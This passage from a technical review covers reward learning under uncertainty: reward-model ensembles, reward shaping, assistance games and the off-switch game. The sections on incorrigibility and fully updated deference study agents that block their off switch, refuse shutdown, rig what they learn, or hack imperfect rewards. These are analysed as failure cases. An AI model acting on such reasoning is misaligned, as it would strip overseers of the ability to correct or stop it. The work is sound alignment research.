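Most of the methods described so far start from a hand-written reward function. Often there isn't one, and the agent has to learn the whole function from preferences. The learned function is then the proxy, and it is likely to be wrong wherever the preference data was scarce or mistaken. In a small environment, the agent can keep a posterior over reward functions, which shows where the learned function is likely to be wrong. For language models, researchers have to approximate the posterior.

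### Two draws from the posterior

Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that knows neither the rewards nor how its environment responds to actions. It keeps a posterior over both. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a reward function and a model of the environment from the posterior, then independently draw another of each.
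2. Compute the best policy for each draw.
3. Run each policy once and ask the principal which run was better.
4. Update the posterior.

Every pair of a state and an action has its own unknown reward. The agent describes a run by how often it visits each pair, so the return is a weighted sum of these counts. Let x be the difference in counts between the two runs, and let y be ½ if the principal prefers the second run and −½ otherwise. The estimated rewards are

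r̂ = M⁻¹ Σ yx, with M = λI + Σ xxᵀ

The agent draws reward functions from a Gaussian distribution with mean r̂ and covariance β²M⁻¹, where β keeps the distribution wide enough for the proofs. M has almost the same form as the matrix that Pacchiano and colleagues use for their confidence set, so draws vary most where the comparisons provide the least information.

This variation makes the agent explore. If it planned with the posterior mean, both policies would be the same, and comparing them would reveal little. In one of the four-outcome examples, Preference-Based Reward Repair settled on an outcome worth 4 and never tried the one worth 9. Suppose a posterior gave the untried outcome a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, gave the current favourite a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1, and put the other two far below. A draw would rank the untried outcome first about 17% of the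 time, so at least one of the two policies would choose it in 31% of rounds, and the principal would soon see it.

Novoseller and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chance that each policy is optimal approaches 1. The proof relies on the same mechanism. If the agent stopped visiting some state and action, their reward would stay uncertain, and a later draw would eventually make it high enough to attract a policy. This is a stronger guarantee than doing no worse than a reference policy. With S states and A actions, regret over T steps eventually grows at a rate of

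S√(2AT log A)

However, the bound is loose. The proof assumes that the probability of preferring one run to another is ½ plus the first run's return minus the second's, so no two returns can differ by more than ½. With six states, two actions and runs of 50 steps, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret until the principal has answered about 10,000 questions.

In practice the method learned faster than that suggests. In three small simulated tasks, where a program gave all the preferences, it did much better than an earlier preference method that explores by taking random actions, and it was competitive with an agent that saw the numerical rewards.

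The method has to solve two planning problems per round. It also needs a list of every state and action, and nobody can list all the responses a language model might give.

### How a reward model produces a lower bound

For a language model, the prompt x is the state and the whole response y is the action. A reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs one number, r(x, y). Developers fit it to people's choices between two responses to the same prompt, using the standard preference loss.

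Developers then use the reward model in one of two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely, usually with a penalty for departing from the original model. Both procedures select for unusually high scores, which are more likely than ordinary ones to be wrong.

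Earlier methods used disagreement within an ensemble to choose questions, but it can also make this search more cautious. Developers usually train an ensemble's members on the same preferences with different random seeds, then take the mean and standard deviation of their scores.

A Bayesian last layer needs only one network. Everything except the last layer stays fixed and turns each response into a list of features z, and the reward is a weighted sum θ·z. With a Gaussian prior on θ, developers approximate the posterior by a Gaussian centred on its peak. The standard deviation of a response's reward is then

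u(x, y) = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), with H = λI + Σ w(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected responses, and w is the slope of the logistic function at their predicted difference in reward. This is the matrix from dueling posterior sampling, with a network's features in place of visit counts.

A cautious system scores each response by a lower bound:

lower bound = mean − c × standard deviation

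The multiplier c sets the degree of caution. In this invented example, five reward models score three responses, and c is 1.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a sound answer | 3.0, 3.2, 2.9, 3.1, 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.16 | 2.84 | 3 |
| B, off topic | 5.5, 5.0, 5.2, 0.8, 1.0 | 3.5 | 2.38 | 1.12 | 1 |
| C, a long list that avoids the question | 4.1, 4.0, 4.3, 3.9, 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.16 | 3.94 | 0.5 |

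If the language model writes only A and B, the mean picks B and the lower bound picks A, because three of the five reward models overrate B and the other two don't. If it also writes C, every rule picks C, including the rule that takes the lowest of the five scores. All five models overrate long lists by about the same amount, so they disagree about C no more than about A, and no value of c would stop the lower bound from picking C.

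Disagreement between reward models can also be meaningless, because each model can add an arbitrary constant to all its scores for a prompt. Three models might score two responses at 1 and 2, 5 and 6, and 9 and 10. All three score the second response 1 point higher, yet the standard deviation of each response's scores is 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues met the same problem when they planned for the worst case. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses it by adding a small penalty during training that keeps the two scores in each comparison centred on zero.

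### Caution as a separate assumption

Researchers have tried several ways to combine an ensemble's scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the main ones from a single formula:

cautious score = −b log(average of exp(−r/b))

The average is over the distribution of possible rewards r. The formula describes an adversary who may replace this distribution with a worse one but incurs a penalty for changing it, and b sets the size of the penalty. The result approaches the mean reward as b grows and the lowest reward in the ensemble as b approaches zero. If the rewards have a Gaussian distribution, the result is the mean minus variance/(2b).

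The Gaussian version can be badly wrong when an ensemble's scores form two clusters. For response B with b = 0.5, the full formula gives 1.35, while the Gaussian version gives −2.17, far below the lowest of the five scores. With only five models, the variance estimate also has a typical error of about 71% of the true variance.

Hahami and colleagues also derive a version of the formula from Bayesian inference alone, with no adversary, but its signs are reversed, so uncertainty raises the score. Ramachandran and Amir show that an agent that only maximises expected return should use the mean reward. Penalising uncertainty therefore requires a judgement that overrated responses are the greater danger.

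### The first tests on language models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles of five reward models. A much larger reward model stood in for the true reward function and labelled 46,000 comparisons. In some experiments the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels, because human raters disagree at about that rate.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles raised the final true score by about 30% over a single reward model, and by about 75% with the reversed labels. With those labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to over-optimisation, in which the true score falls as the learned score rises. Using the lowest score, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean, prevented this.

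In reinforcement learning, the cautious scores reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for departing from the original model. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

Eisenstein and colleagues, working with human preferences, reached a less favourable conclusion. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models by running pretraining (the initial training on general text) five times and fine-tuning each result five times. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. But on two of the three tasks, a pair of models from different pretraining runs scored a different response highest out of 16 more than half the time.

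This makes the choice of ensemble members important. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, the selected summary beat one from the original model 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members did not. The plain mean usually did about as well as the cautious rules, so most of this gain came from averaging out errors rather than penalising disagreement.

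Ensembles did not remove errors that all their members shared. In one task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data were lists, but after reinforcement learning with an ensemble, about half of the language model's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that reward models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction when responses move far from the training data, which is where disagreement between the models would be most useful as a warning.

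Later ensembles need less compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that three output layers on one shared network performed about as well as three separate reward models.

### Which estimate of uncertainty is best

*RewardUQ* (Yang, Stante et al., 2026) compares four ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty: an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a fixed language model, an ensemble of eight lightly modified copies of a language model, a method that switches off random parts of a network, and a Bayesian last layer.

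Each method gives every response an interval, the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation. A judgement between two responses counts as confident if their intervals do not overlap. The researchers rank methods by

score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

The reward model ranks T pairs correctly, CT of them confidently, and F pairs incorrectly, CF of them confidently. A model with T = 80, CT = 40, F = 20 and CF = 4 scores 0.37. With 12 confident mistakes instead of 4, its score would fall to 0.14.

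The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings, but it did worse than the ensemble of small networks when both were trained on the UltraFeedback dataset. The starting network and its size affected the results more than the method did. Methods that keep the language model fixed did much better when that model had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose models, so they may have underestimated these methods.

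For two representative models, predicted preference probabilities differed from observed frequencies by less than 0.1 on average, and the intervals' bounds were off by less than 0.01. Larger models tended to be overconfident when they were wrong, which partly offset their gains in accuracy.

The Bayesian last layer in this comparison gave only a rough posterior. To save computation, the researchers omitted the weights w from the formula for H. These weights are at most ¼, so omitting them treats each comparison as at least four times as informative as the model implies, which makes the intervals too narrow.

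A more serious limitation is that *RewardUQ* measures uncertainty on a fixed benchmark and does not train a language model against the scores. The shared preference for lists appeared only after such training, so good uncertainty intervals on a benchmark may not prevent reward hacking.

Two other papers do report less reward hacking during training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) gives uncertain rewards less influence on a language model's updates. It reports less reward hacking than the standard algorithm and better responses on three preference datasets. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces a reward when ensemble members or human raters disagree about it, and reports 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking in grid environments. Both methods depend on disagreement or some other sign of uncertainty, so an error that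 all the models and raters share could still affect training.

### A posterior that changes with examples

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) uses a distribution to let a reward model adapt to new preferences without retraining. The model takes two responses to judge, along with example comparisons that reflect the new preferences. It outputs a Beta distribution over the probability that a person with those preferences would choose the first response.

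A Beta distribution has two parameters, a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b), and it gets narrower as a + b grows. The network gives each response a utility and a measure of evidence. The difference in utility determines the mean through the logistic function, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and the evidence determines the width. Training minimises

loss = −E[log z] + λ × KL(Beta(a, b), uniform)

Here z is the probability of the answer the person gave. The last term pulls the distribution towards a uniform prior.

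If the network could set its output freely for each comparison, the best output would be Beta(1 + 1/λ, 1). At λ = 1 this is Beta(2, 1), the ordinary Bayesian posterior after one answer, with a mean of 67%. Hong and colleagues mainly use λ = 0.1 and divide it by the number of examples. With one example the optimum is Beta(11, 1), with a mean of 92%, as if the person had given the same answer ten times. With eight examples it is Beta(81, 1), with a mean of 99%. The standard preference loss would instead keep pushing the predicted probability toward 100%. But the width of the distribution depends partly on λ, which is a training setting, and not only on the evidence.

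The pull towards the prior made the model's judgements follow the example comparisons more closely. In one experiment, the researchers reversed a share of the examples and checked whether the model reversed its own judgements equally often. With 32 examples, the average gap between the two shares was 0.26 for a model with the standard loss, 0.25 for the Beta model without the pull, and 0.10 for the full method. All three models had the same training data and example format, so the improvement came from the pull and not from the Beta distribution alone.

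Accuracy improved much less. On the RM-Bench benchmark, the method scored 60.5% with one example and 70.8% with 64. An ordinary reward model scored 70.2% without any examples, and the difference is smaller than the variation between repetitions. The main advantage is therefore flexibility, which is also a risk. When the examples favoured harmful or dishonest responses, the model applied that standard with up to 89% accuracy.

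Hong and colleagues also trained a small language model to solve mathematical problems with this reward. The model solved 53.8% of test problems, compared with 51.4% when trained with an ordinary reward model and 50.4% when trained with a program that checked the final answers. With λ = 0.5 it solved only 50.2%, so the advantage depends on λ.

The reward in this test was the utility multiplied by the evidence. This product is not a lower bound, and it depends on the arbitrary zero point of the utilities. For example, a response with utility 2 and evidence 1 scores below one with utility 1 and evidence 3. Subtracting 3 from both utilities reverses this order without changing any predicted preference.

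### Shaping the score without tracking uncertainty

A much simpler method keeps one reward model and changes how its scores enter training. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the score r with

shaped reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref)))

where r_ref is the score of the original model's response to the same prompt. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this is the probability that a person would prefer the new response to the original one, assuming the reward model is right. The rule needs no further answers from people and keeps no record of uncertainty.

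Shaping never changes which of two responses to a prompt scores higher, so it would make no difference in best-of-n sampling. It changes how much the language model gains from a higher score. Suppose the original response scores 1, and a single reward model scores A at 3.0 and C at 4.1. Moving from the original response to A gains 2, and moving from A to C gains another 1.1. After shaping, these gains are 0.38 and 0.08. The language model still has an incentive to produce C, but a penalty for moving away from the original model can now outweigh that incentive more easily. This works even for an error that every member of an ensemble would share. However, shaping reduces the incentive for excellent responses just as much.

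Fu and colleagues tested the rule on a language model with 2 billion parameters. They trained it for one pass through the prompts, and another model then judged its responses against the original model's. The win rates are adjusted for length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Score on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Unshaped score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
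| Score from five reward models with averaged weights | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Score rescaled to the range seen so far | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Shaped reward | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The unshaped score did so badly partly because the penalty for departing from the original model was very weak. In a separate test, a stronger penalty also improved the win rate.

Much of the benefit may come from more stable training. The algorithm uses a second network, called a critic, to predict future rewards, and very large rewards are harder to predict. Shaping helped less with an algorithm that has no critic, and one of four base models showed no collapse even without shaping. Fu and colleagues also found that shaping did little to improve the best version of the language model reached during training. It mainly kept performance high for longer, so developers did not have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

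On a different dataset, two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of responses themselves. They preferred the trained model's response 70% and 71.5% of the time, close to the automatic judge's 68.5%.

The shaped reward beat the combination of five reward models, but this comparison did not test caution, because averaging the networks' weights produces a single reward model and discards the disagreement needed for a lower bound. Fu and colleagues note that developers can combine shaping with other defences. For example, they could apply shaping to an ensemble's lower bound, which would penalise responses like B for the disagreement and limit the gain from responses like C.

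## Assistance games and the value of remaining uncertain

Ensembles and posteriors over reward models can make an agent more cautious, but people usually give their judgements only before the agent acts. In an assistance game, the agent keeps learning from the person while both of them act. This setting provides the strongest argument for keeping a distribution over reward functions, because an agent that is unsure what the person wants has a reason to ask and to let the person stop it.

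### A shared reward that only one player knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game between a person and a robot with a single reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). Here s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the two players' actions, and θ describes what the person wants. The value of θ is drawn at random from a prior that both players know, but only the person sees it. At each step both players act, observe each other's action and receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies that maximizes the expected total reward.

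Teaching and learning can both raise the total reward, even though the reward function has no term for either. In one example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, with θ equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02, while one of each is worth 1. A person who ignored the robot would make two staples, and the robot would then make 90 more, worth 45.9. Making one of each instead would lose the person 0.02, but the robot would then make 50 of each, worth 50. In the best pair of policies, the person makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does not account for this kind of teaching, because it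 assumes that the person is simply doing the task well.

Games with private information are usually very hard to solve. In an assistance game, θ is the only private information, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a planner can treat the game as a problem for one agent that cannot see the whole state. They also prove that the robot needs only the current state and its posterior over θ to act optimally. Once the person stops providing evidence, the robot plans as if θ were equal to its posterior mean.

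### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the idea to a robot that a person can switch off. The robot can act at once and bypass the switch, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off. Being off is worth 0.

Suppose a household robot is about to throw out a pile of old papers. This is worth +10 if the principal wants the space, which has a probability of 0.7, and −15 if the papers matter. Acting at once is worth

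0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5

A principal who knows which case is true would allow the action in the first case and stop it in the second, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The robot gains 4.5 by leaving the switch alone because the principal's choice carries information about the action's value.

A robot that keeps only the point estimate 2.5 calculates no such gain from waiting. It expects a sensible principal to approve the action, so waiting and acting are both worth 2.5. If it assigns some probability to the principal pressing the switch by mistake, it prefers to act.

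Now let the principal make the wrong choice with probability e in either case. For the uncertain robot, waiting is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 15 × e = 7 − 11.5e

| Chance of a wrong choice | Waiting, uncertain robot | Waiting, point-estimate robot | Acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 5.85 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 3.55 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 |

Waiting no longer benefits the uncertain robot once e exceeds about 0.39, whereas any chance of error makes waiting the worse choice for the other robot. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reaches a similar result for people with limited rationality, in which an agent leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's utility.

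When the robot's belief about the action's value is Gaussian, with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² × (average slope of the person's response) − |μ| × P(the person overrules the robot)

The slope measures how much more likely the person is to allow the action as its value rises. With a mean of 2.5, a standard deviation of 10 and a perfectly rational person, the two terms are about 3.87 and 1.00, so the gain is about 2.86. A power cut that stopped the robot equally often would have a slope of zero, because it doesn't depend on the action's value, and waiting for it would lose 1.00. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

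A robot should not always defer to people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. Making a robot as uncertain as possible is not a solution either. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and exaggerating that uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

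### When an uncertain agent still refuses to stop

The example assumes that the principal knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant with code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

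| User's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user does best to allow the code on 2.0 and refuse it on 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code at once and asks only about new code, the average payoff is 1.75. The best policy therefore has the assistant act without asking a perfectly rational user half the time. In some games, giving the user more information makes the assistant defer less. An assistant can always defer without loss if the user already knows everything it knows, but this is least likely with very capable systems, which are the ones people would most want to be able to stop.

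Repeating the game causes a different problem. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) consider a game of 100 rounds in which the robot proposes an action and the person responds by switching it off. The robot learns that this action is bad, but it could use the other 99 rounds to find a better one, so it stays on and does nothing for a round. Letting the person answer "wait" as well as "switch off" solves this, because an order to switch off then means that no other action is worth trying. If questions take up the person's time, however, the robot will sometimes act without asking, and people don't want to be asked about every trivial action. Freedman and Gleave also note that their disobedient robots mostly pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the plan that the person rejected. That is a much milder failure than disabling a switch to go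 ahead.

A more serious objection, from *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018), is that the off-switch result assumes the robot's prior and reward model are correct, while people want an off switch largely in case something in the robot is wrong.

In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. There is a 10% chance that a programming error changes the minus sign to a plus. The faulty robot then calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It is still uncertain about θ, but both values exceed the safe action's 1, so no instruction can change its choice. When θ is 1, the true result is −50. This happens 5% of the time and adds an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the person can gain from the rest of the game.

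Adding a shutdown instruction makes no difference if the robot weighs it like any other evidence, but it helps if the robot is built to obey it. The person can order the safe action and then a shutdown, which yields 1 with a correct robot and 0 with a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if there is a route on which nobody can give the instruction, the faulty robot takes it. Rewarding shutdown heavily makes even a correct robot shut down. Compensating the robot for exactly the reward it would lose by shutting down works if avoiding the shutdown button lowers its reward by 0.01, but fails if avoiding it raises its reward by 0.01.

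Carey concludes that designers should look for shutdown mechanisms that need less of the system to be correct, such as one that depends only on a small module they can verify. This is a strong argument against relying on uncertainty alone, but a weaker one for a point estimate, since a single reward function with the same sign error would be just as dangerous.

### Fully updated deference

Even a robot that learns correctly has less reason to defer as it learns more. Suppose the household robot watches its principal for a month, and the probability that the papers matter falls from 30% to 1%. Acting is now worth 9.75 and waiting for a perfect decision is worth 9.9, so the robot does better by acting than by consulting a principal who errs more than about 1.5% of the time.

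Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that this affects the robot's behaviour long before it finishes learning. An uncertain agent might prefer shutdown to acting on its current guess, because people would then pursue what they really want. But it may do better still by avoiding shutdown, learning as much as it can and then acting on what it has learned. With a principal who errs 10% of the time, waiting for a decision about the papers is worth 5.85. If the robot could block the switch and find out the truth, that would be worth 6, after deducting 1 for doing so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their model, in which the person's decision is the robot's only source of information.

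Making the uncertainty impossible to resolve would not help. An agent that can learn nothing more plans using the posterior mean, which is one fixed reward function. If the agent could learn nothing about the true reward function from human behaviour, it would also have no reason to defer to people.

A good reply to this objection is that if the prior includes the true reward function and the agent interprets evidence correctly, the agent refuses to stop only when stopping would be worse for the principal. Blocking the switch to get 6 instead of 5.85 is the better choice by the principal's own standard. The danger comes from agents that become confident in the wrong values, so the objection reduces to Carey's. Arbital largely accepts this, and says that a prior that reliably led to the right values would reduce the problem to building an agent with that prior. The disagreement is about whether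 anyone can write such a prior. If nobody can, people need a way to stop the agent that still works when it has learned the wrong values, and uncertainty about θ does not provide one.

Defenders can also argue that an agent will take a long time to fully learn something as complicated as human wishes, so its uncertainty could make it easier to correct for a useful period. This seems plausible, but the argument's strength depends on how quickly the agent becomes confident, and a wrong model can make it confident early.

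### Agents that influence what they learn

An agent that acts while it learns may also affect the answers it gets. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) call a learning process riggable if the average reward function it arrives at depends on the agent's policy.

Their example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Success as a banker gives a reward of 10, and success as a doctor gives 1. The mother will recommend banking and the father medicine, but asking the mother subtracts 1 from the reward. The child asks the mother and gets 9, since asking the father would give only 1. Yet if the reward function were fixed to either career, asking the father would be better by 1. The child gives up reward under both candidate functions to end up with the one that makes a high reward easier to get.

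In a grid version, both parents would say doctor. An agent that hasn't asked them gives each career a probability of one half, so it avoids both parents and walks straight to the banker's money. It calculates that this is worth 4.9, but under the reward function either parent would have named, it is worth −0.1.

As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the true reward function as the one the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy, such as always asking the mother. The agent's actual behaviour can then provide evidence about that function but cannot change it. In the first example, an agent that already knows what the mother would say goes directly to the money without asking.

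A properly defined assistance game already has this property, because chance fixes θ before the agent acts. The researcher Rohin Shah argues that the best policy for such a game therefore cannot rig its own learning. Armstrong (2020), in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, replies that the assumptions linking what people do to what they want can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a person refuses heroin when asked, but would ask for more after being forced to take it. An agent that assumes the person always knows and pursues a fixed reward function has to find one that fits both facts. One candidate gives heroin a low value if the agent asks first and a high value if it doesn't. The agent may then conclude that forcing heroin on the person is best, without having rigged its learning.

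Shah agreed that assistance games do not solve this problem. The exchange narrows the objection considerably. The Bayesian form rules out rigging, but it does not determine which human responses count as evidence of what the person wants. That depends on a model of human choice, and errors in such models also affect methods that correct a specified reward function.

### Oversight between training runs

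Methods that correct a specified reward function build human oversight into the training procedure, so it does not depend on the agent's reasoning. In Preference-Based Reward Repair, people judge each new policy between rounds of training and decide whether to use it or reject it and train again. The policy itself acts on a single reward function, like the robot with the point estimate of 2.5, and so has no reason to ask or wait.

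This separation removes one of the incentives that concern Armstrong and colleagues. An agent that optimises a reward function while still learning it has an incentive to influence the person's feedback. A policy that trains on a fixed corrected reward gains nothing from influencing the next correction. It may still mislead the people who compare its runs, but only if the current reward favours misleading behaviour.

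Repairing the reward function between rounds of training protects people only if faults appear during training and people can still stop the agent afterwards. A robot that acts on a repaired reward function and accounts for its off switch when planning would treat being switched off as lost reward. Repair therefore suits a traffic controller that people can test in a simulator better than an agent that keeps learning and acting among people who may need to interrupt it.

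A third possibility is to reward deference directly. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an agent chooses at each step between acting on its own and asking for oversight. The off-switch game is a special case, but here the incentive to ask comes from the learned reward structure instead of uncertainty about what the person wants, so the agent could keep asking after it had become confident. But designers have to get the reward for asking right, and Carey's shutdown rewards show how sensitive behaviour can be to small errors in such a reward.

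### Assistance in Minecraft

For years, researchers tested assistance games only on tiny problems, usually with about ten or fewer possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much larger one, set in a version of the building game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant cannot see. The space measures 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Both players receive a reward of 1 whenever either of them correctly places or removes a block, and −1 for each mistake.

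A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this task. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost reward, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. Its neural network estimates the probability of each type of block at each location and predicts the person's next action. A search algorithm adapted from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go, uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions. Because the network gives separate probabilities for each location, it needs about 11,000 numbers instead of a probability for every possible house.

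The assistant also needs a model of the person to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses, trained a network to imitate them, and combined it with planning. This model built at about the same speed as real people, whereas pure imitation was too slow and pure reward maximisation too fast. The table shows results with this simulated person on 1,000 houses.

| Assistant | Person's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
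|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts what the person would do | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study with real players, participants took significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than when working alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, against 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how it handled corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

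These results show that an agent can act usefully on a distribution over an enormous number of goals, but they provide much less evidence about safety. The players followed a visible plan, the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, and nobody tried to switch the assistant off, so the study did not test a prior that excludes the true goal. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not compare their assistant with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they considered hard to apply to this game.

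They suggest extending the method to language models. Each message would count as an action, a hidden task description would serve as θ, and a second language model would judge whether the conversation had completed the task. The assistant would then benefit from asking what the user meant, and would gain little from merely appearing to succeed. But the second model's judgment would itself be a proxy, and training could exploit its mistakes.

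AssistanceZero also simplifies the game by first fixing the model of the person and then training the assistant to respond to it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains why solving for both players is harder. What the robot learns from an action depends on what the person would have done with every other goal, so changing the person's policy changes the meaning of every action. In the paperclip example, making one of each means "θ is exactly one half" under one policy and "θ is near one half" under another.

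Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give the first efficient algorithms with guarantees for learning how both the person and the assistant should act in a repeated game. In each round the person observes something hidden from the assistant, which sees only the person's actions. Over T rounds, the pair earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best joint policy's total reward, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. They also prove that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable. The running time grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions, but the algorithms would still be far too slow if each of the 10⁴⁰⁰ houses counted as a separate state.

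## What each method asks of people, and the cost of a wrong assumption

Every method in both families needs information from people. The principal may supply a proxy or answer comparison questions. The engineers who build the agent supply the rest, such as a list of features or an assumption about how people choose.

| Method | Reward function from a person | Features | Prior | What links the evidence to the true reward | Reference policy | Answers in the experiments | Training or planning |
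|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-Based Reward Repair | One proxy | No | No | Bradley-Terry model | Yes | 361 to 6,241 simulated comparisons per round | One new policy per round |
| Residual reward models | One starting reward | No | Implied by the limit on the correction | Bradley-Terry model | No | 500 to 10,000 simulated comparisons, or at most 400 human ones | One run, during which the reward changes |
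| Occupancy penalty | One proxy | No | No | Correlation between proxy and true reward | Yes | None | One run per penalty strength |
| Inverse reward design | One proxy | Yes | Yes | Rationality constant and the designer's environment | No | None | One planning problem per sampled proxy |
| Independent reward design | One proxy per environment | Yes | Yes | As above | No | Five proxies per person in the grid study | As above, for each environment |
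| Active inverse reward design | Choices among candidate proxies | Yes | Yes | As above | No | 20 simulated choices | Behaviour of every candidate, computed in advance |
| Dueling posterior sampling | None | List of states and actions | Yes | Linear model of preferences | No | One simulated comparison per round | Two planning problems per round |
| Ensembles of reward models | None | No | No | Bradley-Terry model | The original language model, if there is a penalty | 46,000 simulated comparisons | Several reward models, then one language model |
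| AssistanceZero | None | No | Collection of houses | Learned model of how people build | No | Recordings of five people, then the user's own actions | One long run |

A method can have a long list of requirements without creating more work for the principal. Inverse reward design has one of the longest lists, but engineers can supply everything except the proxy.

### Two claims about saved effort

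Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that correcting a proxy saves effort because it takes fewer comparisons than learning a reward function from scratch and doesn't require the principal to provide a prior.

The PBRR experiments measured the first saving with a program playing the principal. PBRR had a clear lead after two rounds in three of the four tasks. Those two rounds took 722 answers on the tomato grid and 12,482 in the pandemic task, so correction requires fewer answers, but still too many for most principals.

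Fewer answers might be enough, because the researchers chose the size of a round partly to limit how often they had to train a new policy, which takes 8 million simulated steps in the traffic task. Smaller rounds could save people's time but would require more computing. The comparison leaves out the work of writing the proxy, which the experiments took from earlier research. The proxy has to be informative, since PBRR failed on the tomato grid when the proxy was random.

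The second saving has been argued for but not measured, and whether it holds depends on the Bayesian method. Inverse reward design also takes a single proxy. It needs no comparisons, and its experiments used a default prior that no designer had to describe, so it takes less of the principal's time than PBRR does. But engineers have to choose features, model how the designer picks a proxy, and record which environment the designer had in mind.

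The user study of separate proxies timed real people, but it compared two ways of writing proxies, so it does not show whether proxies or comparisons are less work. There is good evidence that correction takes less effort than learning from scratch, but it has not been shown to take less effort than Bayesian methods.

### How experts design a reward function

Most of the methods in the table start from a reward function that a person wrote, so how people write reward functions matters. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error.

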